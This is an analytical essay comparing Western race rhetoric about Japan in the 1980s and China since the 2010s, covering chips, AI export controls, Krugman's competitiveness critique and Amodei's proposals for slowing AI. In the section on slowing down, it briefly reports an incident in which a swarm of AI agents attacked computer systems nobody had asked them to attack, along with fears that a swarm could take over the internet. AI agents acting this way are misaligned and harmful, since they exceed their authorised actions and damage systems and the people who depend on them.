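# Technology races as political rhetoric: Western alarm about Japan in the 1980s and about China since the 2010s

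## What a technology race is, and the two cases in outline

In politics, a technology race is a contest between countries to lead in a technology they consider decisive for their wealth or security. Twice in the past half-century, Western governments have said they were losing, or about to lose, such a race to an Asian rival. From about 1979 to the mid-1990s the rival was Japan, and the worry was about memory chips, computers and consumer electronics. Since the mid-2010s the rival has been China, and the worry has been about chips again and, above all, artificial intelligence (AI). Most of this rhetoric has come from American politicians, officials and industrialists. The British government joined in both times, as did the European Community and, after 1993, its successor, the European Union (EU).

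Race rhetoric is public language that presents technological development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. It usually has four parts: a named rival, a technology on which much else depends, a finish line or a point after which the loser cannot catch up, and a call for national effort. *Battle for The Future*, a late-1980s article in Time, has all four in its opening sentence. It warned that unless the United States matched Japan's research effort, "the race to dominate 21st century technology may be over before it ...". The White House used the same parts in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race". It wrote that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards, and that it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026).

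The finish line is usually the vaguest of the four parts. Nothing in the sentence in Time defines losing. When speakers do describe it, they tend to describe dependence on the rival. In the 1980s a group of American writers known as the revisionists held that Japan had a different, state-guided kind of capitalism and warned that the United States would end up as Japan's economic colony. Vice President Vance has said that a pause in American AI development could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

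Much talk about competition lacks one or more of the parts. *Mainframes*, a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, covers more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. It sorts by purpose the language that treated AI as a competition, such as "arms race", "Sputnik Moment" or "battle for talent". Most writers used such language to explain the state of the world. A smaller but growing share used it to argue for a change of course or to criticise the language itself. In the United States, those who used it to argue for a change came most often from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department. The sample is narrow and dated, with only three outlets and nothing after 2019. Still, the number of articles with such language rose over the period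 while its share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015, so an increase in race headlines is poor evidence of growing alarm.

### Sputnik as the model

Later speakers often take their model of a technology race from the American response to Sputnik 1, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Many Americans took the launch as proof that their country was falling behind. Within a year Congress had created NASA and voted new money for teaching science, and in 1969 American astronauts walked on the Moon. The episode had a rival, a technology, a national effort and, unusually, a clear finish line. Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, think the race metaphor suited the space programme because of that finish line and does not suit AI, which has no equivalent of the Moon landing.

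People have compared both Japanese and Chinese technology to Sputnik. A 1980s article on Japanese plans for intelligent machines, *Intelligent supercomputers*, was subtitled "the Japanese computer sputnik". In late January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that rivalled the best American ones using a fraction of the computing power that people had assumed necessary. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", according to *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, celebrated R1 as having come out of nowhere and put China in front.

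### Three things the word "race" covers

Much of the disagreement about Japan and China arises because people shift between using "race" to mean measured competition, a government's stated aim of winning, and political rhetoric.

Measured competition is how different countries' firms and laboratories compare on some count, such as market share or the number of technologies in which one country leads. The General Accounting Office, or GAO (1992), the auditing arm of Congress, made such measurements when Senator Lloyd Bentsen asked how the American position in high technology had changed over a decade, particularly relative to Japan. In the same year The American Prospect (1992), a magazine that favoured more public investment, gathered studies by American agencies, business groups, the European Community and Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). All of them showed a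 sharp drop in the number of commercial technologies in which the United States held a clear lead. Because MITI and the Americans agreed, the finding is hard to dismiss as American panic. But these counts don't establish a final winner, since a country that loses a lead in one year's figures can regain it later.

In 2017 China's cabinet set a date for achieving AI leadership, and in 2025 the White House declared dominance in AI its goal. These aims do not necessarily put the two countries in the same race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the observation that "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", and the two sides may be trying to win different things. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on different kinds of AI progress from American ones, partly because of limits on their industry and partly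 because of what Beijing wants.

Talk is everything that politicians, lobbyists, executives and journalists say about the contest, whether or not the measurements and stated aims support it. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), an early paper on the subject, distinguishes the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race, such as developers cutting corners. The distinction is useful, though talk of a race can cause a real one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but may feel forced to if the race narrative takes hold.

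### Japan, 1979 to the mid-1990s

The Japan case begins with an admiring book, *Japan as Number One: Lessons for America* (1979), by the Harvard sociologist Ezra Vogel. He wrote it because American carmakers were struggling against Japanese competitors, according to *Ezra F. Vogel*, a profile by Harvard's Fairbank Center for Chinese Studies. Vogel credited Japan's success to close cooperation between an able civil service and private firms, an education system that prized consensus, and a communal spirit. He argued that Americans should look hard at how the Japanese state ran industrial and trade policy. The book had reportedly sold more than 450,000 copies in Japan by February 1980, when The Christian Science Monitor reviewed it in *What can Japan teach us?* Vogel conceded that the Japanese system was harsh on misfits and did little for creativity, and the reviewer complained that he never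 showed how Americans could take the good without the bad.

Vogel's argument is hardly race rhetoric by the four-part test, because he asked Americans to learn from Japan and set no finish line. Other writers took up his picture of a capable state and made it more threatening. Chalmers Johnson, a political scientist and the intellectual source for the revisionists, put MITI at the centre of his account in *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982). Western observers came to credit the ministry with using industrial policy to direct Japan's industrial rise. Industrial policy is government support for chosen industries or technologies through subsidy, protection or coordination.

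American critics of Japan came to believe that their country's security and prosperity depended on its own firms and laboratories leading in technology, a view known as techno-nationalism. *The Fight Over High-Tech Supremacy Isn't New* (Daniels and Krige, 2019) traces this thinking in the case of chips, which were transforming weapons as well as personal computers. Japanese firms made chips for civilian devices at a fraction of what American defence contractors paid for theirs. Critics concluded that military strength now depended on dominating commercial markets, and that the United States had to shield its knowledge from Japan, an ally.

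The main events run as follows.

- **1979:** Vogel publishes *Japan as Number One*.
- **1980:** The trade subcommittee of the House of Representatives circulates a study of Japanese industrial policy.
- **1982:** Japan begins the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year state programme to build computers for AI.
- **1983:** Time covers the project under the headline *The race is on to build fast, "intelligent" machines*.
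- **1983–84:** Britain and then the European Community launch computing research programmes of their own.
- **1986:** Washington and Tokyo sign an agreement on trade in chips.
- **March 1987:** Senators bring a resolution on Japanese violations of the agreement, which the Congressional Record lists.
- **September 1988:** American business leaders warn of lost markets, under the headline *U.S. Has Lost Lead in High Technology, Study Warns*, in the Los Angeles Times.
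- **1989:** James Fallows, a revisionist, publishes "Containing Japan" in the Atlantic Monthly.
- **1990–91:** Japanese share prices and then land prices collapse.
- **1991:** Jon Woronoff answers Vogel with a book called *Japan as (Anything but) Number One*.
- **1992:** The Fifth Generation project ends, and Michael Crichton's anti-Japanese thriller *Rising Sun* becomes a bestseller.
- **Mid-1990s:** Japan's economy stagnates, American computing firms recover, and the alarm fades.

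Alarm about Japan faded while the country was still powerful. William Dirickson, a naval officer, notes in *From Cooperation to Competition* (2020), his master's thesis comparing the two rivalries, that by 1994 Japan was the nearest peer of the United States in both economic output and military spending.

### China, 2015 to December 2026

The China case begins with two government plans. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued Made in China 2025 in May 2015. This industrial policy covers ten manufacturing sectors, including information technology (with chips), robotics, aircraft, electric vehicles and medicines. Its aim was for Chinese sources to supply 40 per cent of core components and key materials by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, under which China was to keep pace with the leading countries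 by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Western speakers have quoted both plans ever since. The 2030 date can easily be mistaken for the end of a race, but the State Council did not say that whoever came second would be shut out.

- **May 2015:** China issues Made in China 2025.
- **July 2017:** China issues its AI plan.
- **August 2017:** President Trump signs a memorandum on China's treatment of American technology and intellectual property.
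- **2018:** Washington puts tariffs on Chinese goods under Section 301, the provision of US trade law that lets the president retaliate against unfair practices.
- **January 2019:** The US Justice Department indicts Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company.
- **March 2019:** The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes China as a "systemic rival".
- **July 2020:** Britain orders Huawei's equipment out of its 5G telephone networks by 2027.
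- **March 2021:** A US national commission on AI tells Congress and the president that the country must win the AI competition.
- **October 2022:** Washington imposes export controls, legal limits on sales abroad, on advanced chips and chipmaking machines for China.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1.
- **July 2025:** The White House publishes "Winning the Race".
- **2026:** Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, meet in May, September and November.

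At the third of these meetings, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, although their countries kept competing "for AI supremacy" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) reported that new American curbs on AI chips were already straining the truce.

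Europeans use the language too. 

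## The case that the threat was real and the alarm useful

Some of the people who raised the alarm about Japan knew the country at first hand. Clyde Prestowitz, who wrote *Trading Places* (1988), had negotiated with Tokyo for the US Commerce Department, and James Fallows had lived in Japan. Those who raise it about China include officials who have run American policy and executives who build AI. Their arguments differ in detail, but most of them follow the same steps:

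1. The technology is decisive, so a country that falls behind in it loses wealth or military strength that it cannot make up elsewhere.
2. Early leads compound, so catching up gets harder with every year of delay.
3. The rival's government coordinates its firms and breaks rules that others keep.
4. Private firms will not respond in time if left to the market.
5. The government must therefore act, and soon.

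Few writers give every step of the argument equal weight, and the steps they emphasize affect the policies they ask for. Those who think the rival cheats want trade penalties, while those who think American firms invest too little want public money for research.

### Chips, AI and military strength

The most careful case about Japan came from the Defense Science Board (1987), a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon. Its task force on foreign chips, led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine, questioned some 50 witnesses over ten months and reached unanimous findings. It argued that American forces relied on better technology to beat more numerous enemies, that electronics did most to improve weapons, and that chips did most to improve electronics. In its view, a country had to make chips in huge numbers to lead in them, and only commercial customers bought enough. American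 firms were losing those customers to Japan. The task force expected that technical leadership would soon follow manufacturing abroad, leaving American forces dependent on foreign suppliers for their best chips.

The most alarming number concerned DRAMs, the standard memory chips on which manufacturers learned to make everything else. In just over a decade, the American share of the most advanced DRAMs had fallen from nearly 100 per cent to less than 5. But that figure covers only "merchant" firms, which sell chips to other companies, and leaves out IBM and AT&T, which made chips for their own machines. With those two included, the American share of all chips fell from 67 per cent in 1975 to 50 per cent in 1986, a serious decline but not a collapse, while Japan's rose from 25 to 39. The task force preferred the narrower count because IBM and AT&T sold little to defence contractors.

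The task force also conceded that the military's existing dependence on foreign chips was modest, and that buying them did no great harm as long as American firms could make substitutes in time. It feared that those firms would lose that ability and that a war would then cut off supplies. It also feared that the Soviet Union, about five years behind in chips, would get the technology more easily once production moved overseas. The task force saw the Soviet Union as the enemy and Japan as an ally that had become too important a supplier.

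The case for alarm about China takes fewer steps than the case about Japan, because China is both a technological rival and a possible military enemy. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The commissioners wrote in their final report of March 2021 that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and that fighting AI-equipped forces without AI would invite disaster. Schmidt then founded a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue the work. When it released its first report in 2022, its adviser Nadia Schadlow called China both the "most capable technology peer" of the United States and its "most threatening military rival".

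At the think tank's summit that September, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made the narrower claim that only a few technologies mattered this much (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He named computing (including chips and AI), biotechnology and clean energy, and supposed that 80 per cent of the country's success would depend on 20 per cent of technologies.

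Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues, but he finds the step from a lead in AI to military domination badly underexplained. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he asks which capability the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last. One country might have the best model while the other has more AI at work in its factories. A lead would matter if, say, China could attack American weapons through their software and Americans could neither detect nor repair the damage. The 1987 task force had at least tried to be this specific, by naming a product and explaining how it mattered on the battlefield.

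### How a lead grows

Arguments that technological leads compound rely on different mechanisms. For the Defense Science Board's task force, the mechanism was profit. A new generation of DRAM arrived about every two and a half years, and tooling up for one cost well over $100 million, so a firm that was six months late could lose decisively. It earned less, spent less on research, and was even later with the next generation.

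The task force's own figures show the limits of this. American firms had held nearly the whole DRAM market and lost it in about a decade. Japanese firms overtook them by investing about 35 per cent of sales in plant and equipment every year from 1970 to 1985, against 20 per cent for American merchant firms. A lead provides money for the next round of investment, but the leader still has to make it. This is a good argument for public support, but a poor one for the idea that a country can win the race permanently.

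Sullivan was more worried about what advanced chips make possible in other fields. The AI commission had wanted American chipmaking to stay at least two generations ahead of China's. Eighteen months later Sullivan said in a speech that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough, and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. In *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag*, a trade columnist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judged parts of the speech familiar and parts new. The remark about leads was a real change of aim, because officials can tell when they are two generations ahead, but a lead can always be larger.

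The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argues that if most of the world builds on American chips, models and software, these will become the standard, other countries will find it costly to switch, and the United States will collect the economic and military benefits. The plan therefore calls for selling American AI to allies as well as keeping advanced chips from China.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed the boldest mechanism, in which a small lead might grow because AI systems can help build better ones. In an essay of early 2025, which 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quoted and criticised, he wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He called this a possibility. It would require AI to speed up the leader's research more than the follower's,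 and the follower to be unable to copy the results. Faster progress across the whole industry would not show that either condition holds.

### What the rival's government does

In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, Chalmers Johnson contrasted the American government, which mostly sets rules for competition and leaves the outcome to firms, with Japan's "developmental state", which decides which industries the country should have and helps firms build them. MITI's officials steered cheap loans, tax breaks and import licences towards favoured industries, but left the firms in them to compete with one another. Johnson's history stops in 1975 and does not describe a race. But if Japan's success came from policy, its officials could try to repeat it in computers and chips.

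Prestowitz blamed Washington, as his subtitle, "How We Allowed Japan to Take the Lead", makes plain. On his account, Japanese officials treated chips as a national priority and protected the home market while firms built up capacity, but American officials handled each complaint as a separate trade dispute. Fallows's argument in "Containing Japan" (1989) depended even more on the nature of Japan itself. He thought Japan could not restrain its own economic expansion, because its political system favoured producers over consumers and nobody in it had the power to stop the expansion. He concluded that other countries would have to limit it.

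Augustine's task force agreed about the coordination but considered the cheating minor. Augustine wrote that blaming foreign competitors' conduct would be a "gross oversimplification". The task force mentioned Japanese trade barriers and dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) but concluded that ending them would not rescue American firms. It put more weight on the size and diversification of companies such as Hitachi and Toshiba, which could support a chip division through a slump. It noted that these companies shared basic research, often under MITI's leadership, and then competed fiercely on products. It also listed American failings, including occasional poor quality and neglect of technical training. These findings did not, on their own, justify punishing Japan.

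The accusation against China is different. At the AI commission's summit in July 2021, Sullivan (2021), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, treated technology as part of President Biden's question of whether democracies or autocracies would serve their citizens better. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI, and it names the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use AI to entrench authoritarian rule. The revisionists feared that Japan's government was too good at building industries, whereas Anthropic's fear is about what China's government would do with the technology, however well it picks industries.

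### Why firms would not respond alone

In 1987 the Pentagon bought less than 10 per cent of the world's chips by value and about 3 per cent by number. It needed a healthy American chip industry but was too small a customer to sustain one. American chip firms also had to earn higher profits than their Japanese competitors to attract capital, and they cut research when profits vanished. The task force therefore asked the Pentagon for about $200 million a year over five years for a manufacturing institute. A consortium of American firms would run the institute and contribute about $250 million at the start.

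Writing that March in *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, Brian McCarten agreed that relying on foreign electronics was dangerous for the armed forces, but thought the Pentagon was the wrong institution to fix the problem. The revisionists argued that prices alone would not open the Japanese market. As evidence, they pointed to the yen, which roughly doubled against the dollar between 1985 and 1988. That should have made Japanese goods more expensive and American ones easier to sell, yet the American trade deficit with Japan stayed large.

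The AI Action Plan hardly used this part of the argument. Under the plan, private firms would win the race if the government cut regulation and made it easier to build data centres and power supplies. Amodei sees a market failure that is almost the opposite of the one in 1987. He thinks commercial incentives drive AI firms to go too fast and neglect safety, and that chipmakers will sell to China if left to themselves. He wants the government to restrain both.

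### Slowing down without falling behind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that, in what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

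Under his plan, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Democratic governments would also seek agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes and attacks a passage in which Amodei wrote that any slowdown in AI development must be "limited by the lead" that democracies hold over authoritarian regimes. Amodei argued that if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Those projects would then run the risks that American ones were avoiding or, if they escaped them, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

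Amodei treats the American lead as time for safety work. A six-month lead gives American companies six months to spend on safety, and without a lead they have no time for it. Anything that holds China back adds to that time. He would deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, tighten security at American companies, and stop Chinese firms from training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. On this reasoning export controls make caution possible, so a person can consistently want both. He had reasoned similarly in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, where he said that those who feared China would jump ahead if American laws slowed AI were "absolutely correct". Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, on his essay of January 2026, reports that he asked democracies to move fast enough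 to outpace autocracies yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

The lead may be too small to allow enough time for safety work. Anthropic wrote that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" on the quality of models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI, thinks safety would take many years of slower work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, concludes that the United States probably needs an international agreement and should pause its own AI research to show China that it is serious. If talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. Those who oppose any slowdown object that it would help China, as in the title of Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

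*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that Beijing will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to encourage a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China's AI progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. It urges Washington to pursue safety talks with China while keeping its export controls, and welcomes the hotline for AI incidents that the White House arranged with Beijing in September. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reports that by early October Trump had turned down wider cooperation on safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.

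### The argument from unequal errors

People who admit they are unsure whether a rival is a threat often still favour acting, because they think wasting money on a needless programme is a far smaller mistake than ignoring a real threat that could endanger the country's security.

Suppose a government loses 1 unit by acting against a threat and 20 units by failing to act against a real one. If the chance that the threat is real is *p*, the government loses 20*p* units on average by doing nothing. It should therefore act whenever *p* is above 1/20, or 5 per cent, even if the threat is probably not real.

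The result changes if racing itself does harm, through accidents, hostility or neglected safety. If that harm is 4, the total downside of acting is 5, and the threshold rises to 5/20, or 25 per cent. The threshold rises further if acting only partly works, because a policy that prevents half the loss saves 10*p* instead of 20*p*.

| Cost of acting | Share of the loss that acting prevents | Acting pays if the chance of a real threat is above |
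|---|---|---|
| 1 | all | 5% |
| 1 | half | 10% |
| 5 | all | 25% |
| 5 | half | 50% |
| 5 | a quarter | never pays, since even a certain threat only breaks even |

The numbers are invented, and the calculation also assumes that there are only two options, that all the costs fit on one scale, and that acting does not change the chance of the threat. The last assumption is doubtful for China. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan before the advantage became permanent. A race could therefore help create the danger that people cite to justify it.

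The argument fits the 1987 proposals quite well. McCarten put their total at $2 billion over five years, when the Pentagon was spending nearly $300 billion a year, and a research institute was unlikely to provoke anybody. The argument fits an all-out race in AI much less well. A one-in-five chance of an accident as bad as losing the race would add a harm of 4, and Amodei takes accidents of that order seriously. The argument is also easy to abuse. If the loss is raised from 20 to 2,000, acting is worthwhile at any chance above 0.05 per cent, so a speaker who makes the stakes sound large enough can justify nearly any programme against nearly any rival.

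### Whether the alarm about Japan succeeded

Defenders of the alarm argue that Japan's threat to the computer industry receded because the alarm frightened American politicians and managers into acting. They won the 1986 chip agreement, set up the consortium that the Defense Science Board wanted and improved their factories. Many people instead conclude that the alarm was mistaken, since Japan did not take over the industry. People reasoned similarly about the year 2000 computer bug. Programmers spent years repairing old software, little went wrong on the day, and many people decided that the repairs had been unnecessary.

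The reply is coherent but proves nothing by itself, since a false alarm and a successful one both end with no disaster. Other evidence could separate them. A recovery that began before anyone acted on the alarm could not be credited to the alarm. If American firms did no better in the chips that policy covered than in those it left alone, the policy probably did little. It also matters who displaced the Japanese firms. The 1987 task force had already noted Korea as a growing producer, and Japanese losses to Korean firms would not be an American policy success. Finally, the collapse of Japanese share and land prices in 1990 and 1991 would have hurt Japan's companies whatever Washington had done about chips.

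Forecasts made at the time offer another test of the alarm. The task force expected that other kinds of chip, including microprocessors, would very probably follow DRAMs abroad. *Our Endangered Industrial Base*, a 1987 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, took up the warning and predicted that if the trend continued, American forces would depend on foreign suppliers for critical capabilities within a decade. If American firms stayed strong in microprocessors without winning back DRAMs, then the task force was wrong that losing DRAMs would lead to losing other chips, and a rescue of the DRAM business cannot explain the recovery.

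Supporters of export controls on China already make a similar claim. Anthropic partly credits the controls for the democracies' lead in computing power, and says the task now is largely to avoid wasting that success. Chhabra (2025), who testified for the company before the Senate that December, also said that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough, and that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was still the biggest controllable factor in whether China closed the gap. Both statements may be true, but if supporters take a wide gap as evidence that the controls work and a narrow one as evidence that they are too weak, no outcome counts against the controls. Supporters could make their claim testable by predicting how far behind Chinese models will be under a given set of rules.

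## The case that the rival was misread

People who raised the alarm about Japan and China treated countries as teams, each with its own firms, and assumed that one team's gain was the other's loss. Some critics answer that large firms no longer belong to one country in the way this view assumes, or that rich countries hardly compete economically at all. Others accept that countries compete but think the alarmists should have looked at who used a technology rather than who invented it. Some researchers add that Americans mistake China's goal, and that China is not racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people.

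### American firms with Japanese factories

Robert Reich, then at Harvard, attacked techno-nationalism in "The Rise of Techno-Nationalism" (Atlantic Monthly, May 1987). The Reagan administration had just put punitive duties on Japanese electronics. In *A Plea to Revamp National Psyche*, a Los Angeles Times interview about his book *Tales of a New America*, Reich treated the duties as a smoke screen. The American companies that complained about Japan were also hurrying into joint ventures there. Texas Instruments was making its most advanced chips in Japan, Motorola and AT&T had chip ventures there, and IBM was setting up a research facility in Tokyo. American carmakers bought Japanese chips, robots and engines.

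If Reich was right, a duty on Japanese goods did little for American manufacturing but let American companies profit as middlemen, selling Japanese products to American buyers.

Reich thought the problem was how American companies treated their workers. He reported that Japanese-owned factories in the United States were much more productive than comparable American-owned ones, even though both employed American workers. The Japanese-owned companies offered profit sharing and job security, and their top managers earned about six times as much as their lowest-paid workers, compared with twenty times elsewhere. This is useful evidence that Japan's advantage could be reproduced in the United States, but weaker evidence that the treatment of workers caused it, since the Japanese-owned plants may also have been newer and better equipped.

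The joint ventures fit the Defense Science Board's fears as well as they fit Reich's argument. In a war, chips that Texas Instruments made in Japan would still have had to cross the Pacific to reach the United States. Reich showed that a firm's nationality was a poor guide to where it worked, which is a reason to distrust market shares that count firms by nationality, but he did not show that location was unimportant. He also feared that within five to ten years the United States would follow England into decline. Critics later portrayed him as more of a globalist than he was. *The Perils of Techno-Globalism* complained that his writings had greatly strengthened the belief that technology was making big national institutions obsolete.

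### Whether countries compete as companies do

Paul Krugman, then an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rejected the comparison between countries and companies. In *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession*, an article in Foreign Affairs, Krugman (1994) disputed President Clinton's remark that each nation is "like a big corporation competing in the global marketplace". A company that cannot pay its workers and suppliers closes, but a country does not. Coca-Cola sells almost nothing to Pepsi's workers, so one company's success tends to come at the other's expense. But the United States, Europe and Japan are each other's main customers and suppliers, so growth in Japan gives American exporters richer customers and American shoppers better goods.

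The trade balance does not show which country is winning either. Mexico ran huge surpluses during its debt crisis in the 1980s because foreigners refused to lend it any more money, and large deficits after 1990 because they had regained confidence in it.

Krugman accepted that foreign competition could, in principle, make a country poorer. If its firms could keep selling abroad only by lowering their prices, each shipment of exports would buy fewer imports, even if its workers produced more every year. He looked for this effect by comparing two official measures of the American economy. Real gross national product (GNP) measures how much the country produces, because it adjusts exports for changes in export prices. Command GNP adjusts exports for changes in import prices instead, so it measures how much the country can buy. If exports are 10 per cent of output, as they roughly were in America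 at the time, a 10 per cent fall in their price relative to imports reduces what the country can buy by about 1 per cent.

If competition from Japan and Europe had been making Americans poorer in this way, purchasing power would have grown much more slowly than output.

| Average yearly growth per hour worked | 1959–73 | 1973–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Output (real GNP) | 1.85% | 0.73% |
| Purchasing power (command GNP) | 1.87% | 0.65% |

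Growth in output per hour and in purchasing power both slowed sharply after 1973, and Krugman calculated that the fall in domestic productivity growth explained 91 per cent of the slowdown in purchasing power. The gap between the two growth rates, 0.08 points a year, adds up to about 1.4 per cent over the seventeen years to 1990. Had output per hour kept growing at its earlier pace, it would have been about a fifth higher by 1990. Krugman reported similar results for the European Community and Japan.

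The figures are strong evidence that Americans were not losing much through import and export prices, but much weaker evidence about why productivity slowed. If Japanese competition had pushed Americans out of industries where workers learn fastest, or whose products make other industries more efficient, the damage would have appeared as slow productivity growth at home. Krugman's comparison would have counted it as domestic. The Defense Science Board's task force feared a loss of this kind in chips.

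Krugman did examine some versions of that fear. Lester Thurow, a colleague at MIT and author of the bestseller *Head to Head*, had blamed trade deficits for a 6 per cent fall in American real wages under Presidents Reagan and Bush. Thurow thought the deficits had pushed a million people out of factories, where jobs paid 30 per cent more than in services. But the country had well over 100 million workers, so moving a million of them into lower-paid jobs would reduce the average wage by less than 0.3 per cent, about a twentieth of the fall Thurow wanted to explain.

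Krugman also criticized *Minding America's Business* (1982), in which Ira Magaziner and the same Robert Reich had urged the country to move into industries with high value added per worker. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it spends on materials and other supplies. Krugman checked the official figures for 1988. Cigarette makers ranked first with $488,000 per worker, followed by oil refiners with $283,000. Carmakers had $99,000 and electronics firms $64,000, slightly below the $66,000 average for all manufacturing. High value added per worker mostly reflects expensive machinery, so a government that followed the book's advice would have backed tobacco over computers.

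This refutes the rule but does little to weaken the case for chips. An average for all electronics may combine advanced chip plants with simple assembly work, and one year's value added leaves out what other industries gain from better chips.

### The replies in Foreign Affairs

Foreign Affairs printed replies by Clyde Prestowitz, Thurow, the German Social Democratic leader Rudolf Scharping, Stephen Cohen and Benn Steil, and Krugman answered them in "Proving My Point". Steil took his title, "Careless Arithmetic", from Krugman's charge against other writers. The main objection was that what a country makes matters, as well as how much, and Thurow summed it up in his title, "Microchips, Not Potato Chips".

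The title recalls a quip that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2012), a Washington think tank, attributes to Michael Boskin, an adviser to President George H. W. Bush. He supposedly saw no difference between a hundred dollars of potato chips and a hundred dollars of computer chips. ITIF objects that a country that keeps losing industries will have nothing others want to buy and will have to borrow to pay for its imports. An economist like Krugman would reply that the currency would then fall until exports became cheap enough to sell. A falling currency does make people poorer by raising import prices, but up to 1990 the loss was small. ITIF's better argument is about the decades after an industry leaves, when the skills and suppliers around it have gone too.

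The think tank had made a much worse argument the year before, when ITIF (2011) wrote that refusing to believe that you are in a race is "a sure sign that you're going to lose". By that reasoning, nobody could dispute that there was a race, because doing so would count as more evidence of losing. ITIF supported the remark with a ranking that put the United States last of 40 for improvement in innovation over a decade. Such a ranking favours countries that start far behind, so it is a poor way to tell who leads.

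A reviewer in The New York Review of Books made a more modest reply. He or she agreed that training, research and investment matter more than trade barriers abroad, but thought that removing those barriers could still raise American living standards a little. Krugman's figures are compatible with this. *The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness* argues instead that policy-makers never understood competitiveness quite as Krugman assumed, and that its link with protectionism was weaker than he thought. If so, fewer officials held the doctrine he refuted than he supposed, though Clinton did compare nations to corporations.

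Krugman conceded that countries always compete for status and power, and that faster growth raises a country's political rank. He denied only that Japan's rise lowered American living standards. Because Japan was an ally under American military protection, an economist could reasonably leave the question of power aside. Krugman's concession matters more in the case of China, because Sullivan, Schmidt and Amodei worry chiefly about what a hostile government could do with chips and AI. His comparison of output with purchasing power doesn't address that worry.

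### Cash registers in the high-technology deficit

Even people who agree that some industries matter more than others can misjudge who is ahead in them. In 1986 the US Department of Commerce reported a deficit of $2.6 billion in high-technology trade, and a number of councils and commissions followed. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, a paper on which technologies deserve a government's special attention, Ding and Dafoe (2021) describe how the result depended on the way trade was counted. For 1985 to 1988, counting by high-technology *industries* gave a deficit of $17 billion, while counting by high-technology *products* gave a surplus of $3.5 billion.

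The difference came from what the department's industry categories contained. Its high-technology category "Office and Computing Machines" included scales, cash registers and similar goods as well as computers. A country that exports $10 billion of computers and imports $7 billion has a $3 billion surplus in high technology when trade is counted by product. If it also exports $1 billion of scales and cash registers and imports $6 billion, the same trade counted by industry shows exports of $11 billion and imports of $13 billion, a $2 billion deficit.

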